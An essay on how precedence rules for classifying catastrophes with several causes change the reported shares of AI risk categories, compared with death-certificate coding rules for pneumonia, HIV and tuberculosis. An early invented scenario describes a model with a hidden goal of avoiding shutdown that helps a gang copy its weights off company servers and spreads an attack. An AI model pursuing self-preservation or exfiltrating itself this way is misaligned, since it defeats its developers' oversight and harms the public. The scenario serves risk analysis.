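# How precedence rules in risk taxonomies shift estimates of which AI threats matter

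## Why catastrophes with several causes are hard to count

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will contribute to harm on the scale of a major war or pandemic. Writers set the threshold in different places. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples of catastrophic harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the word "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population and still allow recovery, and uses "existential risk" when recovery is impossible.

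Researchers sort these possible catastrophes into risk taxonomies, sets of headings usually arranged by cause. The headings help with prevention, because protecting a model from theft takes different work from finding faults inside it. People also use them to ask how much of the danger comes from terrorists, how much from the AI systems themselves and how much from rivalry between the companies that build them. The usual answer is a risk share, the percentage of total estimated risk assigned to one heading.

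If a taxonomy files each catastrophe under a single heading, someone has to choose which cause to file it under when there are several. A precedence rule, written or unwritten, determines that choice. Two analysts who agree on every catastrophe and all its causes can still publish very different figures for the share of catastrophes attributed to each cause if they apply different precedence rules.

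### Three headings, and a scenario that fits them all

Chin reviewed more than a dozen overviews of catastrophic AI risk and found divisions by accountability, timing, type of agent and security domain. Chin calls the categorisation "fairly subjective", but three headings recur under slightly different names.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives, competition or interactions among many actors, with no single actor at fault. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, uses these three categories and adds mistakes, where the system does not know that its actions will cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than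 100 experts, uses malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These match the first three categories only loosely, since "malfunctions" includes ordinary errors as well as loss of control.

The structural heading came later than the usual two, misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed it in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because those two left out harms in which nobody behaves badly and nothing breaks. They point to one reading of the First World War, in which tightly interlocking railway timetables, working as designed, forced states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. They suggest that asking what made a slope so steep may be more useful for understanding an avalanche than asking what set the snow moving.

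In an invented case, two companies are racing to release a powerful AI agent. To save three months, one of them cuts its security budget and shortens its safety tests, so its staff miss that the model has acquired its own goal of gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. The model contacts an extortion gang and helps the gang copy it off the company's servers. The gang uses it to attack hospitals and power grids, but the model spreads the attack much further than the gang wanted, and millions die. The race is a structural cause, the hidden goal is misalignment, and the gang's attack is misuse. Suppose each is a but-for cause, meaning that the catastrophe would not have happened without it.

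Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe a race that leads a company to spend less on information security, after which someone with malicious intent gets hold of a leaked system. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious actor to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They say that their list of risk areas "is not a categorization". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that its categories overlap, and Grey and Segerie expect most real-world AI risks to combine several factors. Taxonomists therefore mostly know about the overlap, but it makes it difficult to assign a percentage to each category.

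Something similar has already happened on a small scale. In early 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed a brittle vision system, which would make the crash a technical accident. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that oversensitive brakes would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

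Careful readers can agree on the facts of the crash and still disagree about which heading it belongs under. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, says the crash had structural causes but could also be described as an accident. A commenter objected that the engineers had put looking good ahead of safety, and that "accident" was the wrong word for such a decision. The post's author conceded that the wording had been too strong, and replied that one could call an event an accident if it is mostly incompetence, misuse if it is mostly malice and structural if it is mostly incentives, but that it is "pretty unclear what 'mostly' means". In a similar argument under another post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent harms somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, lead author of the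 DeepMind paper, answered that calling something an accident does not rule out blame, since people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes.

### How a rule picks the winner

The simplest precedence rules go by time. An earliest-cause rule classifies a catastrophe by whatever began the chain of events. In the invented case that is the race, so the catastrophe counts as structural. Under a last-event rule, the category depends on the final act before the harm. That looks like misuse, because the gang launched the attack, but a coder who dates the harm from the model's later spread could call it misalignment.

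Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the older division into misuse and accidents works as an unwritten last-event rule, because both perspectives tend to focus "only on the last step in a causal chain". *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) likewise treats accidents and misuse as more proximate than structural risk. If structural causes come early in the chain almost by definition, catastrophes that have them will nearly always count as structural under an earliest-cause rule and almost never under a last-event rule.

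Other rules don't depend on timing. An analyst can give one cause priority over the rest, for instance by counting any catastrophe in which somebody intended harm as misuse, whatever else contributed. A decision tree ranks causes by the order of its questions, because the coder works through a fixed list and stops at the first question that fits. If the tree opens with "Did anyone intend the harm?", the invented case is classified as misuse and the coder never reaches the question about the model's goals. If the two questions are swapped, the same case is classified as misalignment.

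In the last form, the coder judges which one label is most important. Grey and Segerie divide risks by who or what "bears primary responsibility", but they give no test for deciding which is primary when a person and a machine both contributed. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has the same problem, although it sorts by effect instead of cause. It groups risks by their "primary impacts" but notes that a single incident often involves several of its five areas.

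A definition can also contain a precedence rule. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. Stopping the gang would have prevented the invented catastrophe, and so would aligning the model. It is therefore not a structural risk under this definition, even though it would not have happened without the race. Anyone who counted with this definition would in effect rank structural causes last, and might not notice. Shah and colleagues do not use it for counting, and for mixed cases they recommend measures from every area involved.

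### One hundred invented catastrophes

An example with made-up numbers shows how far the choice of rule can move the shares. Suppose there are 100 possible catastrophes, all equally likely, and everyone agrees on the causes of each.

| Causes present | Number of catastrophes |
|---|---|
| Misalignment only | 20 |
| Misuse only | 15 |
| Structure only | 10 |
| Misalignment and structure | 15 |
| Misuse and structure | 20 |
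| Misalignment and misuse | 5 |
| All three | 15 |

Start with an any-mention count, which credits a catastrophe to every cause present:

- Misalignment: 20 + 15 + 5 + 15 = 55
- Misuse: 15 + 20 + 5 + 15 = 55
- Structure: 10 + 15 + 20 + 15 = 60

The three figures add up to 170 because 40 catastrophes count twice and 15 count three times. The figure for structure is slightly higher than the other two, which are equal.

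If each catastrophe can have only one heading, the analyst ranks the causes and files each case under the highest-ranked cause present. The three causes can be ranked in six ways.

| Ranking, highest first | Misalignment | Misuse | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, misalignment, misuse | 20 + 5 = 25 | 15 | 60 |
| Structure, misuse, misalignment | 20 | 15 + 5 = 20 | 60 |
| Misalignment, structure, misuse | 55 | 15 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
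| Misalignment, misuse, structure | 55 | 15 + 20 = 35 | 10 |
| Misuse, structure, misalignment | 20 | 55 | 10 + 15 = 25 |
| Misuse, misalignment, structure | 20 + 15 = 35 | 55 | 10 |

Every row describes the same 100 catastrophes, so each adds up to 100. Structure accounts for 60 per cent of the risk if the analyst ranks it first and 10 per cent if last. Misalignment ranges from 20 to 55 per cent and misuse from 15 to 55 per cent. In this example, whichever cause the analyst ranks first comes out as the largest threat. Someone who wanted to show that misuse was the main danger could therefore do so by ranking it first, without disputing any facts.

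Under any precedence rule, a cause is credited with every case in which it appears if it is ranked first, but only with the cases in which it acts alone if it is ranked last. The difference is the number of mixed cases that involve the cause, which in the table is 50 for structure, 40 for misuse and 35 for misalignment. Precedence rules therefore matter most for causes that usually act through other causes, as competitive pressure probably does. Grey and Segerie leave race dynamics out of their three main categories and treat them as a "risk amplifier" that makes the other risks more likely and more severe.

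Rules based on time can be matched to rows of the table if we assume an order of causes. If structural pressure always comes first, misalignment next and the human attack last, an earliest-cause rule gives the top row, with structure at 60, and a last-event rule gives the bottom row, with structure at 10. Real chains vary more than that, and a rule that lets the coder choose could give a result anywhere between those two rows.

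Dropping the single heading does not settle the matter either, because someone still has to choose what to divide by. When the World Internet Conference charted the harms in media-reported AI incidents, it expressed each type of harm as a share of all harm labels, since one incident can carry several. Do the same with the causes here and each total is divided by 170 instead of 100. Structure becomes 35 per cent, and misalignment and misuse about 32 per cent each. Structure is still present in 60 of the 100 catastrophes. (Analysts can also split each case equally among its causes, which gives yet another set of figures.)

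### What it means for a share to distort

Each of the 45 catastrophes with a single cause has a correct classification, and a rule that missed it would be wrong. It is much less clear that the 55 mixed cases have correct classifications, so it is also unclear whether one row of the table is right and the others distort it.

Epidemiologists have argued about this for decades, because most diseases also have several causes. In their standard model, which *Educational note* credits to the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, component causes are sufficient for disease only when they act together. If any one component is removed, that combination no longer produces the disease. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, give the example of smoking and asbestos. Some cases of disease need both exposures, so removing either would prevent them, and these cases can be attributed to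 either exposure with equal justification.

The usual measure is the attributable fraction. With P(D) for the overall probability of disease and P(D | no exposure) for the probability among people without the exposure, it is

(P(D) − P(D | no exposure)) / P(D).

These fractions overlap when they are calculated one cause at a time. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites worldwide figures for deaths from oesophageal cancer: 39.1 per cent attributable to smoking, 31.8 to alcohol, 19.0 to a diet low in fruit, 18.6 to high body mass index and 7.3 to chewing tobacco. These add up to 115.8 per cent, even without including other causes. Levine (2006) explains in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that the same death is often attributed to high blood pressure in one calculation and to high cholesterol in another, so attributing it to one of them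 "is often arbitrary". She cites an older argument by the statistician Oscar Kempthorne that dividing causation among factors that act together is meaningless.

The oesophageal cancer paper gives a limited reason to doubt that conclusion, because it assigns combinations of causes their own shares of the deaths. On its assumptions, the five factors acting separately account for 41.9 per cent, pairs of them for 25.1 per cent and larger combinations for under 8 per cent, with the rest left for other factors. This is a coherent way to make the total 100, but, like the seven-line table of invented catastrophes, it does not divide the credit for a pair between its members. It therefore does not support a single percentage for "smoking" that includes all the shared cases.

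So if "distort" means "depart from the true share", the charge often fails, because there may be no true share. A share can still mislead if people read it as the amount of risk that removing the cause would prevent. If every listed cause in the invented hundred catastrophes is a but-for cause, removing the structural causes would prevent 60 of them. An analyst who ranked structure last would report 10. That is an accurate count of the cases in which structure acted alone, but it understates what slowing a race could prevent by a factor of six.

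The any-mention figure is also not a safe forecast of what prevention would achieve. Levine points out that an attributable fraction equals preventable disease only if some actual intervention removes the extra risk and leaves everything else unchanged. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people with terrible aims. Using such techniques to prevent the 55 misalignment cases might therefore add misuse cases. *Causal models in epidemiology* also notes that an exposure may only bring forward a case that would have occurred eventually. Similarly, the model in the invented scenario might have found another way out a year later without the gang.

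The strength of a component cause also depends on how common its partner causes are, as Rothman and Greenland (2005) stress in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. A gang that wants to cripple hospitals is more dangerous in a world with leaky, capable models than in one without them, even if the gang has not changed. A risk share therefore describes a cause in a particular setting and can go out of date when that setting changes.

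Comparisons between estimates can also mislead. If a research group ranks structure last in one edition of its taxonomy and first in the next, the structural share of the invented hundred rises from 10 to 60 per cent, and a reader could easily mistake the jump for a change in the world. The same confusion can arise between two groups' figures from the same year. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* says that anyone who makes claims about "the proportion of AI x-risk which is structural" needs to specify which concept they mean. The post argues that the proportion makes no sense if structure is only a way of looking at any risk.

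These misreadings matter mainly if people act on the percentages, and in health, at least, people seem to want to. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* observes that scientists and decision makers take such figures, "often simplistically", as yardsticks for where to direct research and public health work. This observation doesn't establish whether money follows the figures.

### Why look at death certificates

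Deaths with several causes pose the same classification problem, and statisticians have worked on it for much longer. A person may die with pneumonia, dementia and heart failure, but the main national tables list only one underlying cause for each death. Statistical offices choose that cause by applying written international rules to millions of death certificates a year. When the rules change, as they sometimes do, an office can code the same certificates under both versions, and any difference in the totals comes from the rules alone. No AI taxonomy offers a test on anything close to that scale.

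The comparison is weak in one important respect, because the deaths happened and the AI catastrophes in these taxonomies are forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evidence on risks from future capabilities rests on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Shah and colleagues add that developers cannot wait to see severe harms in the wild before deciding how to prevent them. A catastrophe that has not occurred has no equivalent of a death certificate, so the person who writes the scenario decides which causes go into it. An author who worries mainly about terrorists may leave out the race between companies before anyone codes the scenario. Recoding a fixed set of scenarios would still show how a rule changes their classification, but the number of scenarios doesn't measure how often such catastrophes would happen.

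Forecasts are also open to an error that mostly doesn't affect death totals. Changing the coding rules moves deaths between columns without changing the total, but a forecaster may estimate each heading separately and add up the results. If each of the hundred invented catastrophes has a probability of one in a thousand, and at most one of them can happen, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. A forecaster who adds separate estimates for misalignment, misuse and structure will get 17 per cent by counting every case in which each plays a part, or 4.5 per cent by counting only cases with a single cause.

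## Pneumonia deaths when the coding rules changed

Pneumonia often follows another illness or an injury, so many pneumonia deaths have more than one cause. Recorded pneumonia deaths rose by about half in England and Wales in 1993 and fell by almost a third in the United States in 1999. In both cases, most of the difference came from a change in the rules for choosing one cause per death.

### From the certificate to a single cause

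A doctor certifies a death on a form with two parts. Part I is for the chain of conditions that led to death. The doctor writes the condition closest to death on line (a), what caused it on line (b), and so on back to the start of the chain. Part II is for other conditions that contributed to the death but were not part of the chain. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) describes the US form, which closely follows the format the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends.

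A coder, usually a computer program, then translates the doctor's words into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and picks the underlying cause. This is the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to death or, for a violent or accidental death, the circumstances that produced the injury. In principle, death statistics follow an earliest-cause rule.

In practice the coder needs more than that. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide*, which covers the newest revision of the classification, gives eight steps for finding a "starting point" (SP1 to SP8) and four for checking whether to modify it (M1 to M4). WHO's *International Classification of Diseases* (2019), the manual for the previous revision, has the same two sets of steps.

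Take an invented patient with dementia who has a stroke, becomes bedridden and dies of pneumonia. The doctor writes pneumonia on line (a), stroke on line (b) and dementia in Part II. The coder works through the steps in order:

- SP1 is for certificates with a single cause and SP2 for those with only one line filled in. Neither fits this one.
- SP3 selects the first condition on the lowest line used, provided that it could have caused everything above it. A stroke can lead to pneumonia, so stroke becomes the starting point.
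- SP4 and SP5 are for certificates on which the lowest line does not explain the rest, so the coder skips them.
- At SP6 the coder checks whether something else on the certificate obviously caused the starting point. Dementia is not an obvious cause of a stroke, so stroke stays.
- SP7 and SP8 deal with starting points that are ill-defined or unlikely to kill anyone. Stroke is neither.
- M1 to M4 cover special combinations of conditions, a preference for more specific diagnoses, a recheck of earlier steps, and instructions for surgery, injuries, poisoning and maternal deaths.

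If none of the M steps applies, this death counts as a stroke death, with pneumonia and dementia as contributing causes. Only some of the steps follow the order of events. SP7 and SP8 rank conditions by how informative or dangerous they are, and other instructions give priority to named conditions, such as HIV.

### Rule 3

Suppose the doctor had written only pneumonia in Part I and put the stroke in Part II. SP2 makes pneumonia the starting point, because it is the first condition on the only line used. At SP6 the coder looks at the whole certificate and selects the stroke instead, because it would obviously explain the pneumonia. The coder therefore records the death under the same heading as before.

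SP6 corresponds to Rule 3, or the direct sequel rule, in older manuals. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Instructions for Classification of Underlying and Multiple Causes of Death* (2021) still uses the older numbering. In the ICD-10 wording that Anderson and colleagues quote, the rule applies when the selected condition "is obviously a direct consequence of another reported condition", whether that other condition appears in Part I or Part II of the certificate. The rule exists partly because some doctors mistakenly list the chain of causes in reverse or continue it from Part I into Part II.

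The word "obviously" is difficult to apply because someone has to decide which conditions count as obvious causes of pneumonia. Statistical offices record those decisions in tables that the coding software uses. The second version of the certificate might stay under pneumonia if the list of accepted causes is short, but it goes to stroke if the list is long. As the list grows, pneumonia becomes more like the lowest-ranked cause in the hundred invented catastrophes, which was counted only when it acted alone.

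### England changes its reading of the rule twice

England and Wales changed how they applied Rule 3 without a new revision of the classification. Goldacre, Duncan and colleagues (2004) report in *Trends in mortality for cancers, comparing multiple- and underlying-cause rates* that the national statistical office applied the rule rigorously from 1984 and partly reversed that policy in 1993. Under the rigorous policy, the office did not code a death to pneumonia, heart failure or blood clots if a disease such as cancer was also on the certificate, even when the doctor had named one of those three as the underlying cause.

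The 1984 policy therefore moved deaths out of pneumonia and into the diseases that came before it. Goldacre and colleagues measured the effect on cancers, using a database of every cause on every certificate in the Oxford region, which had about 2.5 million people. In 1979–1983, 139 certificates mentioned prostate cancer for every 100 deaths that coders assigned to it. The figure fell to 119 in 1984–1992 and rose to 130 in 1993–1999. If the number of certificates mentioning prostate cancer had stayed the same, the fall from 139 to 119 would have raised the official death count by about 17 per cent. Most other cancers moved much less.

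For pneumonia itself, the size of the 1993 change is on record because a member of parliament asked about it. In a letter printed in Hansard (1997), the director of the Office for National Statistics gave the January pneumonia deaths for each region and warned that new coding procedures had raised the figures by about 50 per cent from 1993. The regional figures add up to these totals for England and Wales:

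| January | Deaths recorded as pneumonia |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 3,919 |
| 1991 | 3,764 |
| 1992 | 4,073 |
| 1993 | 6,015 |
| 1994 | 6,239 |
| 1995 | 6,467 |

A bad winter is a poor explanation for three high Januaries in a row after three low ones, though it could explain one. Still, the counts cover different deaths in different years, so they reflect real changes in illness as well as coding. Between January 1992 and January 1993, the count rose from 326 to 334 in the Northern region and from 198 to 366 in Wessex. The table alone can't show how much of the difference between those increases came from coding and how much from illness.

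### The same certificates under two sets of rules

Dual coding avoids this problem because it applies both sets of rules to the same deaths. The United States moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 for coding deaths in 1999. To measure the effect, Anderson and colleagues recoded 1996 death certificates, which already had an ICD-9 underlying cause, under ICD-10. Their sample contained 1,852,671 of the 2,314,690 deaths of US residents that year, or 80 per cent.

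For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9.

A ratio of 1 means that the total did not change, although equal numbers of deaths may have moved in and out. For influenza and pneumonia together the ratio was 0.6982, so the new rules assigned 698 deaths to this heading for every 1,000 that the old rules did. CDC's *Comparability Ratio*, an archived page about the same transition, gives 0.6974, the lowest ratio among the causes it covers. The total for influenza alone barely changed, with a ratio of 1.0088, so the fall was in pneumonia.

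Anderson and colleagues attribute the fall to Rule 3, because ICD-10 treats pneumonia as the consequence of a much wider range of conditions than ICD-9 did. For example, someone might be injured and die of pneumonia two months later, with a death certificate that lists the pneumonia in Part I and the injury in Part II. ICD-10 counts this death as an accident, whereas ICD-9 counted it as pneumonia because an injury could displace pneumonia only if it had happened less than four weeks before death.

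The sample was not random. The software rejected about a fifth of the year's records, often because they mentioned rare causes or complications of surgery or contained terms it did not recognise. Staff had coded only 13,703 of these by hand when the report went to press. Anderson and colleagues argue that the missing records matter little for most causes, since a given kind of certificate should move between headings in the same way whether or not it is in the sample. They left out ratios for causes that the sample clearly covered badly. The sample included four-fifths of all deaths, so the missing records probably could not account for most of a 30 per cent fall.

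Their ratios for other major causes show where some of the pneumonia deaths went, but also that Rule 3 was not the only thing that changed:

| Cause | Comparability ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Broader Rule 3 |
| Stroke and related diseases | 1.0588 | Gains from pneumonia |
| Chronic lower respiratory diseases | 1.0478 | Gains from pneumonia |
| Septicaemia | 1.1949 | Gains from pneumonia, and septic shock moved to this heading |
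| Heart disease | 0.9858 | Losses of cardiac arrest deaths exceeded gains from pneumonia |
| Kidney disease | 1.2320 | End-stage renal disease moved to this heading |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | Other dementia terms moved to this heading |

The small percentage change for heart disease is a net loss of 8,841 deaths from that category, mainly because ICD-10 treats cardiac arrest as ill-defined, so the coder ignores it if the certificate gives a more specific cause.

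Cancer coding changed in a different way. If a doctor wrote stomach cancer on line (a) and breast cancer on line (b), ICD-9 coders chose breast cancer because it was on the lower line. ICD-10 coders treat both as original cancers and assign the death to a separate heading for cancers of multiple sites. The death is then left out of the counts for stomach and breast cancer but still included in the total.

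### A new list of leading causes

The top five causes of death in 1996 kept their places under both revisions, but the lower half of the top ten changed.

| Rank | Under ICD-9 | Under ICD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Pneumonia and influenza | Diabetes |
| 7 | Diabetes | Influenza and pneumonia |
| 8 | HIV | Alzheimer's disease |
| 9 | Suicide | HIV |
| 10 | Chronic liver disease | Suicide |

The new rules attributed over 10,000 more of the same deaths to Alzheimer's disease, which entered the list at number eight. Chronic liver disease dropped out even though its count rose by nearly 4 per cent, because a cause's rank also depends on the counts for other causes.

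The rise in recorded Alzheimer's disease deaths came mostly from a broader definition of the heading rather than from Rule 3. About 95 per cent of the increase came from deaths that ICD-9 coders had put under "presenile dementia". ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis of Alzheimer's, so coders counted "Alzheimer's-type dementia" as presenile dementia. ICD-10 coders count any mention of Alzheimer's as Alzheimer's disease. An AI taxonomist who widened "misuse" to include negligence could produce a similar jump without changing the precedence rules.

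The Alzheimer's ratio also went out of date quickly. Doctors wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia" more often each year, so there were more deaths for the new rules to reclassify as Alzheimer's. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the ratio would have been at least 1.69 for 1998 deaths and perhaps 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999 deaths. A correction factor from one year can therefore be wrong for another, even when the rules stay the same.

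US deaths from influenza and pneumonia apparently fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, a drop of 30.7 per cent. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the comparability ratio, which adjusts for the change in coding rules, gives 64,144 and reduces the drop to 0.7 per cent. Nearly all of the apparent fall therefore came from the rule change, not from a vaccine or a mild winter.

ICD-10 may also have changed which cause of death ranked first in Puerto Rico, where cancer replaced heart disease in 2002. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) cites a study that attributed the switch to the new revision, under which coders assigned more deaths to hypertensive disease and fewer to heart disease.

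### A break within one revision

Large jumps can also happen between revisions, when an office updates its decision tables. In *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found one in US deaths from 1999 to 2024. One of their series counted deaths with an infection as the underlying cause and Alzheimer's disease elsewhere on the certificate. In that series, the rate for respiratory infections fell by 75.2 per cent between 2007 and 2008, from 1.020 to 0.253 per 100,000 people, and deaths from genitourinary infections, mostly of the urinary tract, fell from 804 to 12.

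Miao and colleagues link both falls to US coding changes that took effect with the 2008 data. One concerned pneumonia recorded with chronic lung disease. The other used Rule 3 to stop urinary tract infections from being coded as the underlying cause when the certificate also mentioned prostate cancer or stroke.

The evidence for this explanation is the timing, because Miao and colleagues had only aggregated data and could not code individual certificates under both sets of rules. The changes they describe concern lung disease, prostate cancer and stroke, and it is not clear why these would remove so many deaths from a series of people with Alzheimer's disease. Some other change to the tables in the same year may have contributed. A real fall in deaths is much less plausible, however. When Miao and colleagues counted the reverse case, with Alzheimer's disease as the underlying cause and an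 infection as a contributing one, the rate for all infections was roughly stable up to 2008. This second series also included between 1,200 and 2,400 deaths with genitourinary infections every year from 2008 to 2024, although the same infections had almost disappeared from the first series.

### When the doctor gets it wrong

Every change described so far happened after the doctor signed the certificate. Doctors' own errors can shift totals just as much, even when the rules stay the same.

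A comparison of 2003 death certificates with hospital records found that doctors in New York City over-reported coronary heart disease by 91 per cent. In 2009 the city's health department chose the 8 hospitals, out of 64, that reported the highest proportions of heart disease deaths, and trained their staff to fill in certificates properly. *Impact of a Hospital-Level Intervention to Reduce Heart Disease Overreporting* (Al-Samarrai, Madsen and colleagues, 2013) compared the first half of 2009 with the first half of 2010.

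| Underlying cause | Share of deaths before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 69% | 32% |
| Cancer | 11% | 16% |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 4% | 11% |
| Chronic lower respiratory diseases | 2% | 5% |
| Stroke and related diseases | 2% | 4% |

The total number of deaths fell only slightly, from 2,120 to 2,069. At the city's 56 other hospitals, none of these causes changed by more than 6 per cent in relative terms, so a change in the coding rules or in the city's health is unlikely to explain the shift at the 8 hospitals. The shift also doesn't look like a return to normal after one unusual year, because heart disease had accounted for at least 60 per cent of deaths at these hospitals in the first half of every year since 2000. Among patients aged 35 to 74, cancer replaced heart disease as the leading cause.

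The training clearly changed what doctors wrote, but what they wrote afterwards may not all have been right. The age-adjusted share of deaths attributed to heart disease at the 8 hospitals came to within about a percentage point of the share elsewhere, which suggests greater accuracy. But Al-Samarrai and colleagues are wary of the rise in reported pneumonia. A separate city investigation found that 40 per cent of the deaths reported as influenza or pneumonia in January 2010 had other causes, so some doctors may have replaced one vague final event with another.

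In a later New York test, reported in *Test of an Electronic Program to Query Clinicians About Nonspecific Causes* (2014), Korin, Das and colleagues picked a hospital with unusually many unspecified pneumonia deaths and sent 29 certificates back to the doctors. The doctors amended 28 of them, which changed the underlying cause in 27 cases. Many of the amendments were poor, and 12 only added detail about the infection, such as the name of the organism. A health department physician then read the medical records and found a different underlying cause in all 29 cases, 10 of which were then coded as dementia.

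One hospital with an unusual record isn't enough to estimate how common such errors are, but it does show how they interact with Rule 3, which can select only from the conditions that the doctor wrote down. In one of the 29 cases, the reviewing physician named pneumonia as the cause and dementia as a contributing condition, and the coding rules selected dementia. If the doctor leaves dementia off the certificate, even the broadest version of the rule can't replace pneumonia with it.

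Dual coding holds such omissions constant, because both sets of rules are applied to the same words, but it does not correct them. The size of the rules' effect still depends on how doctors fill in certificates. If doctors had left Part II blank more often, Rule 3 would have moved fewer deaths and the ratio for pneumonia would have been closer to 1.

### The case for one underlying cause

The main defence of the underlying-cause rule is that it shows where prevention could start. Anderson and colleagues note that people in public health generally consider the underlying cause the most useful one. Preventing the invented patient's stroke would also have prevented the pneumonia, but curing the pneumonia would have left the patient bedridden and at risk of another infection. The New York health department used similar reasoning in its message to doctors, telling them that pneumonia rarely kills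 without other medical conditions and asking what had put the patient at risk.

On this view, the broader Rule 3 improved the US figures. If strokes and cancers had led to many of the deaths that ICD-9 coders attributed to pneumonia, the old total was too high for the purpose, and the 30 per cent fall corrected it. The distortion appears only when someone compares 1998 with 1999 without accounting for the rule change.

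The rule also keeps the totals additive, so a death removed from one heading must be counted under another. This made it possible to trace the missing pneumonia deaths to the headings for stroke, lung disease and septicaemia.

Both arguments support having a fixed rule, but the argument from prevention has a weakness, because where the causal chain starts is partly a matter of convention. The reviewing physician traced one New York patient's death back through lung cancer to tobacco use, but the death was coded as lung cancer under the rules. That is one step too late in the chain to be useful to someone planning an anti-smoking campaign.

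The earliest cause may also be the hardest to prevent. Doctors have no reliable way to stop Alzheimer's disease, but vaccines and better care for people who have trouble swallowing can prevent some of the pneumonia that kills Alzheimer's patients. Miao and colleagues think these measures probably contributed to the long decline in respiratory infections among people who died of Alzheimer's disease. A table of underlying causes lists these patients' pneumonia deaths under Alzheimer's disease, so a health official looking for preventable pneumonia would miss them.

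## Deaths assigned to HIV, COVID-19 and pregnancy by priority rules

Under Rule 3, the coder must judge whether one condition obviously caused another. For a few conditions, the coder instead follows a standing instruction to assign the death to that condition, even when others contributed. HIV, COVID-19 and pregnancy have all had some version of this priority, and its effect ranges from changing the totals by a few per cent to more than doubling them.

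### Tuberculosis in people with HIV

Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial infection that antibiotics can cure. HIV weakens the immune system and makes people much more likely to fall ill with TB, so many patients have both. WHO's *2.2 TB mortality*, a chapter on deaths in 2020, states that when a person with HIV dies from TB, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) treats HIV as the underlying cause and TB as a contributing one. Only deaths among people without HIV are officially classified as TB deaths. The rule does not require evidence that HIV made the difference in a particular patient, even though someone whose HIV treatment was working well might have caught TB anyway.

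WHO's latest tuberculosis report estimates that 1.13 million people died from TB in 2025, as Smith (2026), in *WHO report*, sets out for the Infectious Diseases Society of America. That total includes 137,000 people with HIV, according to EconoTimes' *India Meets WHO TB Death-Reduction Goal Five Years Late* (2026). For the other side of the comparison, UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026) puts deaths from AIDS-related illnesses in 2025 at 570,000. If that figure includes all 137,000 people who had both infections, reversing the rule gives these totals:

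| Deaths in 2025 | Shared deaths filed under HIV (the ICD rule) | Shared deaths filed under TB |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 993,000 | 1,130,000 |
| HIV | 570,000 | 433,000 |
| Both | 1,563,000 | 1,563,000 |

Moving the 137,000 shared deaths from HIV to TB raises the TB total by 14 per cent and lowers the HIV total by 24 per cent. The percentage change is larger for HIV because its total is smaller. UNAIDS's range for the HIV total runs from 430,000 to 780,000. If the shared deaths stayed at 137,000, the HIV total would fall by 32 per cent at the low end of that range and 18 per cent at the high end.

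Most of the effect is not visible in global figures because it varies by region. In 2020 the African region had 379,000 TB deaths among people without HIV and 170,000 among people with it, so reversing the rule would have raised its TB total by 45 per cent. South-East Asia had 698,000 and 21,000 respectively, so its total would have risen by only 3 per cent. South-East Asia had 1.8 times as many TB deaths as Africa under the ICD rule, but would have had 1.3 times as many with the rule reversed.

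The figures for people with both TB and HIV are also less certain than they look. WHO multiplies the estimated number of new TB cases by the estimated share of patients who die, rather than counting death certificates. Revisions can be large. In March, WHO's *Tuberculosis* (2026) gave 1.23 million TB deaths for 2024, including 150,000 people with HIV, but by November WHO had lowered the 2024 total to 1.18 million. A reader who compared the March figure for 2024 with the November figure for 2025 would see a fall of 100,000 deaths, twice the fall that WHO now estimates.

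Certificates would probably miss many of the shared deaths anyway. WHO's *2. Reduce the burden of TB among people living with HIV* cites a review of post-mortem studies in which TB was the primary cause of 37.2 per cent of HIV-related deaths. Nobody had diagnosed the TB before death in 45.8 per cent of cases. Doctors can't record an undiagnosed infection, so even an any-mention count would leave such a death under HIV alone.

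WHO partly avoids the problem by setting its targets for all TB deaths combined. Its goal of a 35 per cent cut from the 2015 level covers people with and without HIV, so a country cannot get closer to it by moving deaths from one heading to the other.

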